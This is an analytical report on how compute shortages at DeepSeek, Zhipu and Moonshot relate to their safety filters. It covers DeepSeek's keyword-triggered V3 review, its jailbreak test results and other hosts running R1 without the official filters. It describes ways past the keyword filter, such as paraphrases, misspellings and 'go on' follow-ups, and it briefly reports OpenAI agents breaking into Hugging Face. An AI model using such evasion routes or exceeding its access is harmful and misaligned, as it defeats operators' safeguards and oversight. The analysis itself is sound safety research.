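To add capacity in the longer term, DeepSeek plans a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級*. That would be more than 70 times the number of H800 chips it used for serving at the peak in February 2025, although a Chinese chip may do less work than an H800 and DeepSeek would probably use many of the new chips for training.

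## DeepSeek's keyword filter and model review

DeepSeek described the filter around its chatbot in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company calls it a risk control system and recommends that anyone offering R1 to the public build something similar. Software compares each user's message with a keyword list, and DeepSeek-V3 reviews only the conversations that match. The amount of compute the filter uses therefore depends mostly on how many messages contain a listed word, a figure DeepSeek has not published.

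### The two steps

After each answer, software compares the user's message, but not the answer itself, with a list of terms common in unsafe conversations. If nothing matches, the check ends. Otherwise, the system puts the message and the answer into a fixed prompt and sends it to V3, which judges whether the answer breaks any of eleven written standards. Depending on the result, the system may retract the dialogue, removing an answer that the user may already have read.

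DeepSeek writes that it chose V3 "considering the balance between effectiveness and efficiency". V3 has as many active parameters as R1, so it uses about as much compute per token. V3 is probably more efficient because it answers directly, without writing out long reasoning first as R1 does.

Under the prompt, V3 must first analyse the answer in detail and then list the numbers of any standards it breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The standards cover advice on weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals and hacking, as well as self-harm, discrimination, profanity, invented private data and unverified medical or investment advice, so one review can serve as both a content filter and a misuse filter. The first standard includes a warning that users may try to trick the model through role-play or leading questions, and an instruction to count harmful content as a violation even if the answer includes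 a disclaimer.

The published prompt has no separate standard for political content. The closest is a sentence requiring answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, so V3's information about what those rules forbid would have to come from its training. DeepSeek probably enforces most of its political rules elsewhere. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues saw its chatbot block political questions before it wrote anything. A check that runs after the answer can't do that, so the chatbot had at least one filter that the supplement doesn't describe.

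### What the design saves and gives up

Most conversations presumably contain no listed word, so checking them uses almost no compute. The V3 review corrects the list's false alarms. A novelist who asks how detectives recognise poisoning may trigger the list, but V3 can classify the answer as harmless, so it is not deleted. Without the review, DeepSeek would have to delete either every answer that followed a match or none of them.

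The main weakness is that V3 reviews only conversations that the list flags. Misspellings and paraphrases get past keyword lists, and a harmless-looking question can draw a harmful answer, which the list doesn't check. If a user asks about something on the list and then types only "go on", the first answer is reviewed but the second may not be. OpenAI's two-step review instead starts with a classifier, which can recognise some requests that contain no keyword but needs more compute than a list.

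The review also comes late. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's own report that its models wrote an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,200-token answer takes nearly a minute to appear. If V3 then writes a 200-token analysis at the same speed, the verdict comes about ten seconds after the answer ends. By then the user could have read or copied the whole answer. OpenAI's guide *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back text in its developer interface (API) until its checks are finished. Users then wait longer, but they don't see text that fails the checks.

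Users don't wait for the result of a late review, so DeepSeek could queue reviews during busy hours and run them when chips are free. A tester could look for this by timing how long deletions take at different hours. Longer delays at busy times would suggest that the reviews were competing with users for chips.

### DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 on 1,120 questions, with and without the system. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled every answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek checked a sample of these labels and reports that more than 95% matched human judgement.

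It also ran a jailbreak test, which randomly combined the same questions with 2,232 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the results of both tests as percentages of answers.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
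| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The system removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions, but it also removed some that GPT-4o had labelled safe. R1's refusals rose by 21.7 points while its unsafe answers fell by 16.7, so the other 5 points, nearly a quarter of the removals, must have come from answers labelled safe. The same calculation for V3 also gives 5 points. These figures assume that the models gave much the same answers in both runs.

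A third of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions got through. Either the message contained no listed word, or V3 reviewed the answer and passed it. DeepSeek does not report how many answers fall into each group, and a longer list would help only with the first. The results by category suggest that gaps in the list are part of the cause. The system removed 77% of unsafe answers about illegal activity, where questions tend to name a drug, a weapon or a crime, but 54% of those about discrimination, which people can express in ordinary words.

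The system did better against jailbreaks, letting through only 5% of R1's unsafe answers. Jailbreak prompts are long, which gives the list more words to match, and the answers they draw are probably more blatantly harmful. R1's refusals rose by 85 percentage points in this test, so the list must have flagged at least 85% of the messages. But the 2,232 prompts were a fixed set, and DeepSeek doesn't report trying to write prompts that avoid the list, as an attacker who knew how the filter worked would.

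DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions, and gave each safe answer five points, each refusal four and each unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points alone and 85.9% with the system. The score rose in every language, by between 6 percentage points in Khmer and nearly 18 in Bengali. A list of Chinese and English words would miss almost every question in Bengali, so DeepSeek must have a list in many languages, translate messages before matching them, or have skipped the keyword step and sent the test questions straight to V3. The supplement does not explain which. If the list covers all 50 languages, it protects foreign users better than the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which is weak outside English and Chinese.

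On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 alone scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety, and 89.3 with the filter and review system. V3 went from 67.0 to 96.0. With its written reasoning hidden, R1 scored 58.0 alone and 96.3 with the system, which means much of the unsafe text was in the reasoning rather than the final answer. DeepSeek scored this test with GPT-4o too, because it found its first judge, a smaller model, unreliable. It counted every blocked request as safe, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100.

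DeepSeek blames R1's low HarmBench score on copyright, citing a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", but none of the eleven standards in the published review prompt mentions copyright. If most of the failures were of this kind, either V3 caught them under the prompt's sentence about local laws, or DeepSeek uses a version of the prompt with more rules.

DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the risk control system for only one of its six public tests, HarmBench. That difference alone raises R1's average over the six from 85.9 to 95.0. The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the paper, calls the model's own safety "moderate" and its safety with risk control "superior". Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly as few unsafe answers to plain questions as R1 with the system and refused far fewer of those questions, so the "superior" rating depends heavily on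 how one counts refusals.

DeepSeek designed the system, wrote the in-house questions and ran the comparisons itself. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes it as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. However, peer reviewers don't normally rerun a company's tests. In Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who criticised the paper recommends independent audits. An auditor could also measure false alarms on ordinary conversations. DeepSeek wrote its in-house questions to be risky, so its refusal rates don't show how often the system interrupts a normal user.

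### What the reviews cost

The compute overhead of the reviews is f × r, where f is the share of conversations flagged and r is the compute for one review divided by the compute for one answer. DeepSeek publishes neither, but its daily token counts from February 2025 allow a rough estimate of r.

The counts don't include the number of requests, but Atlas Cloud gives the average cache length per output token, which was 4,989 tokens. If all requests were alike, this would equal the input plus half the output, because the cache grows as the model writes its answer. Input was 3.62 times output that day, so the average output would be 4,989 ÷ 4.12, or about 1,200 tokens. The input would be about 4,300 tokens, of which 1,900 did not come from the cache. Long conversations weigh heavily in this average, so the typical request was probably shorter.

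The estimate also depends on how much more chip time it takes to write a token than to read one. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports an outside team's attempt to match DeepSeek's serving speed on 96 H100 chips. Each group of eight chips read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300, so writing a token took 2.35 times as much chip time as reading one. The average request therefore took as much chip time as reading 1,900 + 1,200 × 2.35 = 4,720 tokens, ignoring the small amount spent on cached input.

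The review has four parts:

- **The standards and instructions.** The published prompt is about 700 words long, or roughly 1,000 tokens. It is the same every time and comes first, so a cache can hold it at almost no cost.
- **The user's message.** This is at most the 1,900 uncached tokens, which may also include documents, search results and earlier turns.
- **The answer,** at 1,200 tokens.
- **V3's analysis.** At an assumed 200 tokens, this costs 200 × 2.35 = 470.

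The review's total is 3,570, or 76% of the compute for the original request. V3 has to process the message and the answer from scratch because it can't use R1's cache. Even when V3 wrote the answer itself, it can't reuse its earlier cache, because the review prompt starts with different text. If the user's message were 200 tokens long, the total would be 1,870, or 40% of the compute for the request.

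Comparing prices gives a similar result. At the R1 prices listed by Analytics Vidhya, the average request would cost about 0.40 cents and the longer review 0.23 cents, or 57% as much. The calculation uses R1's prices for both because V3 was priced lower even though it was no smaller a model.

The table applies the two chip-time figures to different flagged shares. The last column is the overhead for long messages multiplied by 1,814, the average number of chips DeepSeek used that day.

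| Conversations flagged | Overhead, long messages | Overhead, short messages | Chips, long messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 69 |
| 20% | 15% | 7.9% | 274 |
| All | 76% | 40% | 1,371 |

Using V3 to review every conversation would have needed hundreds of extra chips at a time when DeepSeek was turning customers away. With 5% of conversations flagged, the keyword list avoids 95% of that compute. For long messages, the reviews take as much compute as running the 0.6B Qwen3Guard on all traffic when the list flags about 2% of conversations, and as much as the 8B version when it flags about 29%. So if the list matches too many ordinary messages, DeepSeek's design can use more compute than running a guard model on all traffic.

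The real share could be anywhere in this range. DeepSeek writes that it designed the list for "comprehensive coverage", which suggests a long list with many false alarms. But programming and homework rarely involve sensitive words, although a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process might match one. DeepSeek's counts may already include the reviews, since V3 does them, but this would hardly change the estimate if the flagged share is small.

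If the flagged share is 1%, dropping the reviews would barely have shortened DeepSeek's queues. At 20%, it would have allowed 15% more answers. DeepSeek could also have gained much of that capacity while keeping the reviews, by removing the keywords that cause the most false alarms. Cutting the flagged share from 20% to 5% would let the same chips serve about 11% more answers, and users would notice only that fewer answers disappeared.

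V3 could also give its verdict without the analysis. This would reduce the compute for the longer review by only about an eighth, and the verdicts might be worse, since language models often judge better when they reason first.

A compute shortage could make this filter stricter. If DeepSeek skipped the V3 review and retracted every conversation that matched the keyword list, screening would use almost no GPU time, but users would lose more answers to harmless questions. Retracting every match would also be the safer choice under Chinese law. A sudden rise in deletions of harmless answers could therefore also be a sign that DeepSeek had cut back its screening.

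### When and where the system ran

It is unclear whether DeepSeek was using this system during the shortage of January and February 2025. Some kind of filter already existed, since a copy of DeepSeek's *Create Chat Completion* from mid-2024, months before V3 came out on 26 December 2024, lists content_filter as a reason for an answer to stop. The supplement describes a later period, as its comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, and scores that DeepSeek copied from a public leaderboard in April.

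The deletions that journalists saw in January only partly fit the description. The system retracts answers, but it runs after the round has ended, and the journalists saw text vanish while the chatbot was still writing. DeepSeek may have been running another check on the answer as it appeared, or it may have changed the system between January and the tests.

The evidence from March fits better. A review after the answer would explain why the blocked answers that Ablove and colleagues recorded were nearly full length, and could also explain why the output filter was inconsistent. The keyword list would flag the same question every time, but the wording of the answer and V3's judgement can vary between tries.

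"Official DeepSeek services" could mean the app and website alone, or the API as well. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists safety among the app functions that the company opened to developers on 13 November 2026, which suggests that API customers did not have the app's full safety check until then. Developers who turn on the safety function get what DeepSeek calls "basic risk control", which reviews both the input and the output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek tells developers with a public service to turn it on and to meet their other legal duties, such as registering the model and labelling AI content.

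This review is off by default. DeepSeek's API reference lists two settings, "high" for basic risk control and "low" for the default checks, which it does not describe. With the high setting, DeepSeek counts the safety review's tokens as output tokens and charges for them. This suggests that a language model still writes out a review, as V3 did in the 2025 design. Because developers pay for at least part of the compute, DeepSeek has less reason to cut this check when chips are short than to cut the one on its free app. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the API review starts with a keyword match or reads every request.

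DeepSeek has replaced its models several times since it tested the system. The API had moved to V3.1 by the time Nature published the paper, and V3.2, V4 and V4.1 followed. DeepSeek has not said which model reviews conversations now, and the choice affects how much compute the reviews need. V4 Flash has about a quarter of V4 Pro's active parameters. If Flash reviewed Pro's answers, a review would take about 20% as much compute as the answer instead of 76%, and flagging 5% of conversations would add 1% to the compute. If Flash reviewed its own answers, a review would still take 76% as much compute as the answer.

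## Zhipu and Moonshot: capped sales and paused subscriptions

Zhipu and Moonshot, both based in Beijing, limited subscription sales in 2026 because they lacked the chips to serve more customers. Each company gave this reason publicly and announced when its limit began, so testers know which weeks to compare when they look for a change in screening.

### Zhipu's cap on its coding plan

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, develops the GLM models and sells programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. In January 2026, its new GLM-4.7 model attracted more users than the company's chips could serve. At peak times, subscribers got errors about simultaneous requests and waited longer for answers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026).

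From 23 January, Zhipu limited new daily subscriptions to 20% of their previous number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* (2026). China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product* gives the limit as 20% of "existing levels", which could be misread as a fifth of all subscribers. Wallstreetcn describes an 80% cut in daily new subscriptions, which matches Bloomberg's report. Existing subscriptions still renewed automatically.

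The cap slowed the growth in demand but did not reduce the load from existing users. On 12 February Zhipu released GLM-5, and traffic overwhelmed the service within hours. Users faced queues, delays and stuttering answers, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). Zhipu had expanded its clusters of Chinese-made chips several times but was still short of computing power, so it publicly invited chipmakers and owners of large computing clusters to help it run the model.

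Zhipu also raised its prices on the day of the release. CnTechPost reports increases of 30% to 60% for the Coding Plan and 67% to 100% for the developer interface (API). Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026) adds that existing subscribers were exempt from the Coding Plan increase.

The shortage continued into April. According to an AI-generated summary in Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026), Zhipu refunded Coding Plan users on 13 April. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed AI agents such as OpenClaw, which need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Zhipu later made its plans' allowances run out faster when demand was highest. On weekday afternoons, Beijing time, subscribers to plans sold before 30 July used up their allowance for its flagship GLM-5.3 model three times as fast as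 at other times.

Zhipu's finances gave it a reason to save compute. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.595 billion yuan on research and development, more than eight times its revenue of 191 million yuan, according to CnTechPost. The spending total doesn't separate the cost of serving users from that of training models, so it can't show how much Zhipu would save by cutting its filters.

### Moonshot's slow models and paused sales

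Moonshot's first well-documented shortage came after it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, when the company admitted that the model was slow. Moonshot later sold a faster version that wrote 40 tokens a second instead of 10, according to AI在线's *Kimi K2 High-Speed Version kimi-k2-turbo-preview Released, Outputting 40 Tokens per Second*. This cut the time to write a 1,200-token answer from two minutes to 30 seconds.

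Slow answers can be a form of rationing. A chip serving many users at once generates more tokens in total, but each user's answer appears more slowly. An operator short of chips can therefore put more users on each one, while faster service usually takes more chip time per token.

Demand rose again after Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot lowered its per-minute token limits for API customers and that some enterprise customers committed tens of millions of dollars to secure priority access. Because these customers were paying for computing capacity in advance, Moonshot could have sold any capacity it freed by cutting its filters.

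The largest surge followed the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* dates the release to 16 July 2026, while Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) gives 17 July. On the evening of 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. In a notice reproduced in full in 杨's *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (2026), Moonshot wrote that requests over the previous 48 hours had approached the limit of its clusters, and promised to use all its existing capacity for current subscribers.

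That promise probably covered only consumer plans. The Korea Times still described K3 as available through the API after the pause began. It also reported that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models, so existing subscribers kept their plans but may not have gotten fast service.

The pause also caused confusion about the plans, because Moonshot intended to sell its Kimi Code programming tool separately from the main Kimi products. In its *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), dated 20 July, Moonshot AI apologised for its earlier explanations and assured paying users that they would keep their benefits.

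Moonshot had probably reopened sales by 19 October. Its *Membership Subscription Benefits* page lists prices for new plans as of that day, from 49 to 1,399 yuan a month. The exact reopening date is unclear, and sales may have reopened in stages, since the company had promised to release new places in batches. The page also tells customers to check whether they are eligible to buy, so some limits may have remained.

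Capacity problems returned within days of K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October. Moonshot apologised for limiting users' requests and using up their quotas unnecessarily, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*. The company gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly allowance and adjusted the model to write less and hand fewer tasks to subagents, which are extra copies of the model that work on parts of a job.

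### How the two firms rationed access

The two companies used many of the same methods, but their API prices moved in opposite directions.

| Method | Zhipu | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new customers | Coding Plan sales cut to 20% of the daily level, January 2026 | New consumer subscriptions paused, July 2026 |
| Slower service | Queues and delays after GLM-5 | Slow answers from K2 and K3 |
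| Usage limits | Allowance used up faster at peak hours | Tighter API quotas after K2.5, request limits after K3.1 Pro |
| API price | Up 67% to 100%, February 2026 | Down by a third from K3 to K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
| Less computing per task | None reported | Fewer subagents and shorter output, October 2026 |

It seems odd that Moonshot cut prices during a shortage. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, down from $3 and $15 for K3. Moonshot may have found a more efficient way to run the model, or it may have cut prices to compete. It also sold a faster version at twice the price for customers who wanted priority.

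Zhipu and Moonshot protected existing customers and made new ones wait or pay more. This helped them keep subscribers, who would cancel if the service became unusable.

Other Chinese companies rationed access in the same period. In April 2026 Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package and often sold out of the premium one, according to Caixin. Its Qwen unit had also suspended non-essential operations during the Spring Festival holiday to free chips for AI models, though Caixin does not say which operations. Alibaba, which has therefore been short of capacity too, develops Qwen3Guard, perhaps the best-documented Chinese guard model.

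American labs also limit sales when chips run short. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan on 11 September 2026 because GPT-6 Astra had increased demand for computing, as IT之家's *OpenAI 明日重开 200 美元档 ChatGPT-Pro 订阅* reports. It planned to reopen subscriptions on 30 September. Days before the pause, OpenAI had launched Astra with monitoring on all outside use involving tools, and said the monitoring used significant compute. So at least one lab turned away paying customers while running compute-heavy checks. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave it a strong reason to keep the monitoring.

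### Evidence about their filters

Ablove and colleagues tested Kimi in March 2025, four months before K2's slowdown, and found that it screened both prompts and answers. Their results provide a baseline for Kimi, but they did not test Zhipu's chatbot.

A tester could put the same 80 questions to Kimi several times each during a shortage and check whether the input filter blocks any of them on only some tries. In 2025, the filter was consistent on every question. If Kimi stopped blocking a question altogether, Moonshot might simply have edited its list of banned topics.

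The timing of K3's release makes this comparison harder. Moonshot ran short of chips within three days of releasing the model, and a new model may refuse different questions even if the filters stay the same. A tester would need to count filter codes separately from the model's own refusals.

Zhipu's cap would make a cleaner test. The company limited sales from 23 January and did not release GLM-5 until 12 February, so GLM-4.7 remained its newest model for nearly three weeks after the cap began. Existing subscribers could have sent the same prompts throughout that period. They would still need results from a time when the service was not overloaded for comparison, ideally also from GLM-4.7.

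Moonshot's notice of 19 July covers demand, capacity and subscription plans, and contains nothing about filtering. As with DeepSeek's announcements, that omission is only weak evidence that the filters stayed the same.

When Zhipu capped sales, it also promised to crack down on "malicious" use, according to China Economic Review, which does not explain the term. Because the promise came in a notice about a shortage, the term probably refers to people who resell access or flood the service with automated requests, rather than people who ask for dangerous information. Checks for reselling and automated traffic can rely on request counts and account records, so they use almost no GPU time and save far more by removing heavy users.

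Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for the open release of K3.1 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Moonshot believes this made the model worse than closed rivals at finding security flaws. The safeguard uses no serving chips, so a chip shortage gives the company no reason to undo it. However, it covers only one kind of misuse and does not show what filters Moonshot runs on its own service.

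### What the firms could save by cutting a guard

The sizes of GLM-5 and K3 allow a rough estimate of how much serving compute a guard model would add for each company. GLM-5 uses 40 billion active parameters per token, according to CnTechPost, and K3 uses 104 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. The table divides the size of each Qwen3Guard model by these figures. Qwen3Guard is an example, and its use here does not imply that either company runs it.

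| Guard | Overhead on GLM-5 | Overhead on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 4B | 10% | 3.8% |
| 8B | 20% | 7.7% |

Zhipu would therefore gain more than Moonshot by replacing the 8B guard with the 0.6B version. Zhipu could serve about 18% more answers on GLM-5, and Moonshot about 7% more on K3.

Even the larger gain would not last long in a surge, because a lab can remove a filter only once. If new subscriptions added 2% a day to Zhipu's load, dropping an 8B guard would make room for about nine days of growth, and dropping a 0.6B guard for less than one. Cutting new sales to 20% of their previous level would slow growth to 0.4% a day for as long as the cap lasted, if existing subscribers kept their usage steady. After 30 days, the load would be 13% higher instead of 81% higher.

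The chips that run a guard may also be hard to reuse for the main model. K3's weights take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so one copy needs at least 35 H100s working together. The 8B guard fits on one chip and could run on older hardware. If Moonshot ran its guards on scattered older chips, switching the guards off would do little to speed up K3.

Coding agents complicate the estimate because they call the model many times for each request. Zhipu estimates that one prompt on its Coding Plan triggers 15 to 20 calls. A guard that checks every call would therefore run 15 to 20 times per prompt, and it may have to reread the growing history each time. A guard that checks only what the user typed would run once, but it would miss harmful instructions hidden in a file or web page that the agent opened, as well as harmful code that the agent wrote.

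K3.1 Pro accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A guard that could read 32,000 tokens at once would need 32 passes to check a prompt that long, so a lab in a hurry might also be tempted to check only the beginning and the end.

The delay added by screening is a weaker reason to cut it when the model is already slow. At K2's original speed of 10 tokens a second, a guard as fast as the one in the *SentGuard* example would finish each check before the next token appeared, if it ran on its own chips.

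Moonshot's changes in October show how much easier it can be to save compute outside safety filters. If writing answers takes half of K3.1 Pro's serving compute, making them 2% shorter saves 1% of the total, which is more than a lab would save by removing a 0.6B guard from a model the size of K3.

### The American rule on rented chips

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 could make computing capacity scarcer for both companies. It requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

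The reported effects so far are on training. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. If it lost all overseas access, it would expect 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. The source said computing capacity available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

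Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late before the rule could have had much effect. One source blamed American labs' defences against distillation, here meaning training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhipu had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

The effect on serving is harder to predict. Reuters describes the threshold as based on the amount of computing power and mentions no exception for serving. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s to serve its users in February 2025, so a comparable service in a single overseas data centre would be well above the limit. But The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that some Chinese companies already run their models on domestic chips, and that labs have preferred Nvidia's for training. Zhipu was adding domestic chips to serve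 GLM-5 in February, so the limit may affect its serving less than its training.

The rule could still affect users indirectly. If Moonshot moved its training to chips in China, training would compete with serving for the same limited supply. But the worst shortages at both companies came soon after new releases, so a longer wait for K4 would give Moonshot more time to add serving capacity before the next surge, although growing use of agents could fill that capacity anyway.

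In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion. If GLM-5.5 also has more active parameters, the delay will keep Zhipu's screening overhead higher for longer, relative to the compute used to serve the model.

If training chips become scarcer than serving chips, a lab also has more reason to keep its safety filter and put off any extra training that teaches its model to refuse harmful requests. The effect is probably small, because teaching a finished model to refuse takes far less compute than training a new one.

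## Where users go when a lab is full: other hosts and downloaded weights

A shortage can leave people with less screening even if the lab keeps all its filters. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so a user who finds the official service full can switch to another company that runs the same model, or download a copy. The lab's filters run on its own servers, so they don't screen these users. The Economist, in the mid-2025 article that Mint republished, says one reason Chinese labs release their models openly is that others can then serve customers the labs lack the chips to serve.

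The article does not cover filters. Whether these users get less screening depends on where they go and on how much of the screening is built into the model.

### R1's other hosts in February 2025

DeepSeek's app began showing "server busy" messages around the Lunar New Year at the end of January. The Caixin cover story *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic* (Liu, Qu and Guan, 2025) reports that internet companies quickly saw a chance to win the app's users by running R1 on their own chips. The later dates in the table come from the article's AI-generated digest, so they may be off by a day or so.

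| Host | R1 available from | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Late January | Developers |
| SiliconFlow, on Huawei chips | 1 February | Developers |
| Baidu's and Alibaba's clouds | 3 February | Developers |
| Tencent's and ByteDance's clouds | 4 February | Developers |
| Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot | 13 February | The public |
| Search in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app | 16 February, as a limited test | The public |
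| Baidu's search engine | 18 February, on computers | The public |

Amazon's cloud offered R1 at about the same time as Microsoft's, according to the South China Morning Post. The big clouds therefore had R1 running before DeepSeek stopped selling API credit around 6 February, so that suspension did not prompt them. They were responding to the model's fame and perhaps to its overloaded app.

The other hosts also competed on price. Baidu charged half of DeepSeek's own price for R1 (Chen and Zheng, 2025, *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek*). Sixth Tone's *Seek and Deploy* reports discounts of up to 80% at Baidu and a two-week free trial. A developer who moved to Baidu that week may have wanted to avoid the queues or to save money.

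SiliconFlow passed its user growth target for the whole of 2025 within four days of adding DeepSeek's models, according to the Caixin digest. SemiAnalysis found from OpenRouter's data that by mid-2025, use of R1 and V3 at outside hosts had grown almost twentyfold since R1's release, and DeepSeek's own share of the tokens was falling every month. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change hosts easily, so they probably moved faster than ordinary users did.

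DeepSeek's own app was growing too. 李 (2025) counts 18.9 million devices using DeepSeek in January 2025 and more than 100 million in March, in *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*, a report for the research firm iResearch. In those first months, the outside hosts mostly added users rather than taking them from DeepSeek. But SemiAnalysis later found that visits to DeepSeek from web browsers had fallen below their level at the release.

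An outside host can also run short of compute. When WeChat's new search feature needed more computing power than Tencent could supply, it sent some of the queries to Yuanbao, according to the Caixin digest. Tencent then had the same reason as DeepSeek to save compute on screening.

### What each version withheld

Researchers and journalists have tested DeepSeek's models in several settings, almost always with questions about Chinese politics.

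| Setting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web chat, running V3 | 240 political questions, five tries each | The filters blocked 88 at least once |
| R1 itself | 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics | On 66 topics the model withheld every answer |
| V3 on Microsoft Azure | 10,030 questions that R1 had withheld | The model withheld 13.4% |
| Six small versions of R1 | The same 10,030 questions | The models withheld 0.15% to 0.30% |

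The first row comes from Ablove and colleagues and the others from *R1dacted*. The rows use different questions and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. They do show two kinds of withholding that look alike to a user. The web chat's filters run outside the model, so they don't carry over to other hosts. R1's own withholding comes from training, so it remains wherever the weights are run.

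R1 seldom refuses outright. In 97.3% of the withheld cases, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock paragraph that praised China or repeated the government's position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. A user who moved from DeepSeek's app to R1 at another host would no longer see answers vanish, but would often get one of these stock paragraphs.

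R1 withholds answers less consistently in other languages. *R1dacted* translated the 10,030 English questions, all chosen because R1 withheld its answer, and found that R1 withheld answers to 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

V3 lost far more of its political screening when it moved to Azure. There it answered about 87% of the questions that R1 had withheld answers to, and it refused only 48 of them outright. Any filter Microsoft ran around the model evidently let nearly all of these questions through. That isn't surprising, since an American company has no reason to block them.

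People who run a model at home usually run a different one from the model in the official app. The full R1, like V3, needs at least nine H100 chips. The versions that fit on smaller machines are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Fortune (2025) reported that censorship was far less consistent on these smaller versions than in the official app, but that difference could come from the change of model as well as from the lack of the app's filter.

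The small versions probably answer freely because few refusals got into their training data. Adding refusals takes little work. *R1dacted* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 refusals about Taiwan, and the model then refused 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but it began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

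Political screening of this kind uses no serving compute and even saves some, because the stock answer is short and comes without reasoning. A lab short of chips could rely on it more heavily and lose nothing when users moved to other hosts.

A host can also retrain a model to remove its censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 topics that the original avoided and released the result as R1 1776. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned, with further filters in the official app.

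Ablove and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's web chat from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 19 and 24 February 2025, and the input filter blocked the same questions in all three places. DeepSeek was still refusing to sell API credit that week, so this is direct evidence that its political input filter kept working during the shortage, including for foreign users. Foreign users who switched to an American host were therefore leaving a service whose filter still worked.

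DeepSeek's API falls between the app and an outside host in safety filtering, because its fuller safety review is off unless developers turn it on. Ablove and colleagues tested only the web chats, so their counts don't measure how much the API withheld.

### Whether hosts replace the missing filter

In September 2025, seven months after the big clouds added R1, DeepSeek advised developers to "adopt comparable risk control measures" (quoted by tech360.tv). R1's MIT licence does not require developers to follow this advice.

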